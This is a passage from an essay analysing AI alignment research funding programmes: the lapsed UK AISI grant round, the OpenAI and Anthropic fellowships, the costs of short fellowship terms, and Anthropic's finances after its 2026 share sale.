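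The UK AI Security Institute hasn't given a reason, but one likely cause is a lack of money. It says it awarded over £27 million in the first round, which is everything the coalition had announced, including the £12 million added in February. Another round would have needed new contributions.

Staff departures are another possible cause of the missing round. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, left to start Resolution with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team, which had run the fund. More of the team planned to follow. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. The Institute had lent applicants its alignment researchers for weeks at a time, and a second round would be hard to run without them. But neither Irving nor the Institute has linked the departures to the missing round.

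The UK AI Security Institute still expects to run other academic grants, but its existing schemes are smaller and mostly about other risks. The Institute's *Grants* lists a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. The fund also accepts other topics, so an alignment team could apply, but a team that had already prepared a proposal for The Alignment Project's maximum of £1 million would have to shrink it considerably.

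A postponed round may still happen in 2027, but postponing it at short notice can leave researchers worse off than if it had never been announced. Someone who turned down another grant in the spring to apply that summer would have lost both opportunities.

### Two pilots

Anthropic originally announced its fellowship as a pilot and made no commitment to further cohorts, saying only what would happen "if we have subsequent cohorts". The six-month pilot started in mid-March 2025 and the next cohort started in October, so there was almost no gap between them.

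OpenAI also calls its Safety Fellowship a pilot, and by early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have announced a second cohort. This isn't evidence of cancellation, since Anthropic continued its programme after a pilot. But a gap between cohorts now looks very likely. The first OpenAI cohort started 23 weeks after the fellowship was announced. On the same timetable, if OpenAI announced a second cohort in early December, the new fellows would start in mid-May, more than three months after the current ones leave.

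### Why some programmes continue

Several of these programmes may have depended on a senior sponsor inside the organisation. OpenAI made no second call for Superalignment proposals after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. Leike went to Anthropic, which launched its fellowship less than a year later with his endorsement at the top of the announcement. The departures from the UK AI Security Institute also fit this explanation. The AI Safety Fund fits it less well, because it outlived the organisation that ran it and has no obvious sponsor at any one company. Google DeepMind's scholarships are also a weaker fit, because they have lasted nine years, probably longer than most managers stay in one post.

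Hiring seems to explain only part of why some programmes last. It is the most popular explanation for the success of Anthropic's fellowship, and more than a third of past fellows have joined the company. A manager who gets new staff from a programme each year can easily justify renewing it. OpenAI also hired from its first Scholars class, and its Fellows worked inside its own teams, but both schemes ended. OpenAI may have hired too few people through them, or found that it could recruit without them. Google DeepMind has kept funding master's students, even though they are years away from a research job.

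The three funds with announced totals (the Superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund and The Alignment Project) have all slowed or stopped after spending most of the money. Regular budgets are harder to study because companies don't publish them in this much detail. Anthropic recruits cohort by cohort without an announced total, which suggests that it pays out of ordinary spending. But explaining a programme's survival by its regular budget is close to circular, since a programme that gets money every year by definition continues. Programmes that seem to have a regular budget can also end. OpenAI Scholars must have looked like one from outside, since it ran every year from 2018 to 2021, but then it stopped.

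An outside administrator could protect a programme from reorganisations at the company. It can keep the programme running after the staff who started it leave, but it can't make the company put in more money. Google DeepMind relied on universities as administrators for years and now relies on charities. An administrator can also close while the companies stay in business, as the AI Safety Fund's did. Constellation handles much of the process for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships, so any difference between them must have another cause.

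Of the four explanations, money set aside in advance seems to account for the most cases. A fixed fund can outlast its sponsor or administrator, as the Superalignment payments and the AI Safety Fund did, but somebody has to decide to refill it. Renewal probably depends more on whether a manager gets something back each year, such as hires or finished research.

All of this rests on very few cases. Seven of the nine programmes are old enough to have held a second round, and only two of those, Anthropic's fellowship and Google DeepMind's scholarships, clearly kept taking new people in 2026. Suppose that survival were pure luck, and that three of the seven programmes shared some trait. The chance that both survivors would be among those three is one in seven. Anyone who tried four unrelated traits would have a 46% chance of finding at least one that seemed to explain survival:

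1 − (6/7)⁴ ≈ 0.46

Some programmes may also still be running only because they are new. The Anthropic Fellows Program is less than two years old, while OpenAI Scholars, which was still running in early 2020, lasted nearly three years before it ended.

### What short terms cost a researcher

Four months is one-twelfth of a four-year doctorate, and even OpenAI's one-year student awards covered only a quarter of one. Many American doctorates take longer than four years. Short terms suit a well-defined experiment with a clever mentor nearby, but they are bad for a theorist or anyone whose first idea fails.

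A fellow on a four-month term who spends three weeks choosing a project and three writing up the results has about 11 weeks for experiments. If the first idea fails after six weeks, five remain for the second. A doctoral student who spent six weeks on a failed idea would lose only about 3% of the time available. Fellows therefore have good reason to choose projects that are almost certain to produce something, which is a poor way to find the unexpected approaches that OpenAI says the field needs.

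Fellows must look for their next post long before their fellowship ends, because applications close months before programmes start. OpenAI's applicants had to apply 19 weeks before their fellowship began, and the fellowship lasts less than 21 weeks. Anthropic's gap is shorter, with an October deadline for a January start, but a fellow who starts in January 2027 will finish in about May.

One suitable post is the MATS Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and is for researchers with their own long-term agenda. The salary is $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no preset limit on compute, according to cleverhack's directory, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The next application window opens in March, when a fellow who started in January will have spent about two months on a project and probably won't have a paper yet.

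The residency also takes at most 30 people a year, far fewer than now go through Anthropic's fellowship. Resolution can't take the rest, because it doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders worry that it may reduce the opportunities for junior researchers, and they want the field to create posts like postdoctoral positions for younger people with their own ideas. Google DeepMind funds something closer to this, postdoctoral fellowships at universities that let fellows choose their own research. But those fellowships cover AI and its scientific uses in general, so few may go to alignment.

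Grants to institutions can cause the same problem. CIFAR, the research organisation behind The Alignment Project's four Canadian grants, guarantees them for only one year, so a professor can't use one to promise a new doctoral student more than a year of support. Universities usually combine money from several sources, so the student may still be funded, but the professor has to start on the next application almost at once.

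Short terms let people find out whether research suits them without a long commitment. An engineer with a mortgage may be willing to leave a job for four months but not for four years. At roughly $125,000 per fellow, Anthropic can support three people for four months or one person for a year. Three short fellowships are better if the field mainly lacks newcomers, but four months is too short to train people who can lead a team, which is what Resolution says the field lacks.

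AI tools may also be shortening research, because coding agents can now write and run experiments that once took weeks. A fellow in 2026 can probably do more in four months than the pilot fellows did in six. The tools help least with learning to recognise a question worth asking, which is the slower part of the work.

### Anthropic's spending after its share sale

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it completed the sale in November. Public shareholders may dislike spending on outside researchers, so the filing is a reasonable place to look for threats to the fellowship.

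Anthropic's legal structure gives its fellowship some protection. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the board, and the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to end the fellowship. But this structure doesn't oblige the directors to keep it, and they could decide that the money would do more for safety inside the company.

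Anthropic can easily afford the fellowship, which has cost an estimated $25 million so far. The company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The fellowship's cost is roughly one five-thousandth of that cash. Anthropic has also committed about $800 billion to computing power, so it may need to raise more money, but cutting the fellowship would save a negligible share of that amount.

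The filing is less reassuring about Anthropic's priorities. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it warns investors the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic still played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write these documents with lawyers and investors in mind, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. A programme that supplies the company with staff should survive pressure from investors more easily than a grant to a university with no obligations to the company.

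Anthropic's new postings fit the same pattern. In the autumn of 2026 it opened a Residency, which it says builds on the Fellows Program, for professors, company founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Residents stay for six weeks to six months and earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, compared with about $200,000 for safety fellows. They also work with frontier models. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting offers philosophers, lawyers and economists $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of work with the company's internal tools, partly on improving Claude. Anthropic is still offering short placements, but it is spending more on each person and involving them more closely in the company's own work.

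Independent researchers could also get money from a fund that Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), eight days before the filing. The fund would hold 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and the board could add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rose by half above a set baseline. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, which would make the initial 5% worth about $87 billion.

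Anthropic would own the fund outright and could use it for large donations to nonprofits, though it has promised only to consider them. It plans to keep its safety research inside the company, arguing that the work has both commercial and public value. Its main example of how it might use the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. A thousandth of the fund would provide $87 million for outside alignment research, more than three times the estimated cost of the fellowship to date, but Anthropic has not committed to this.
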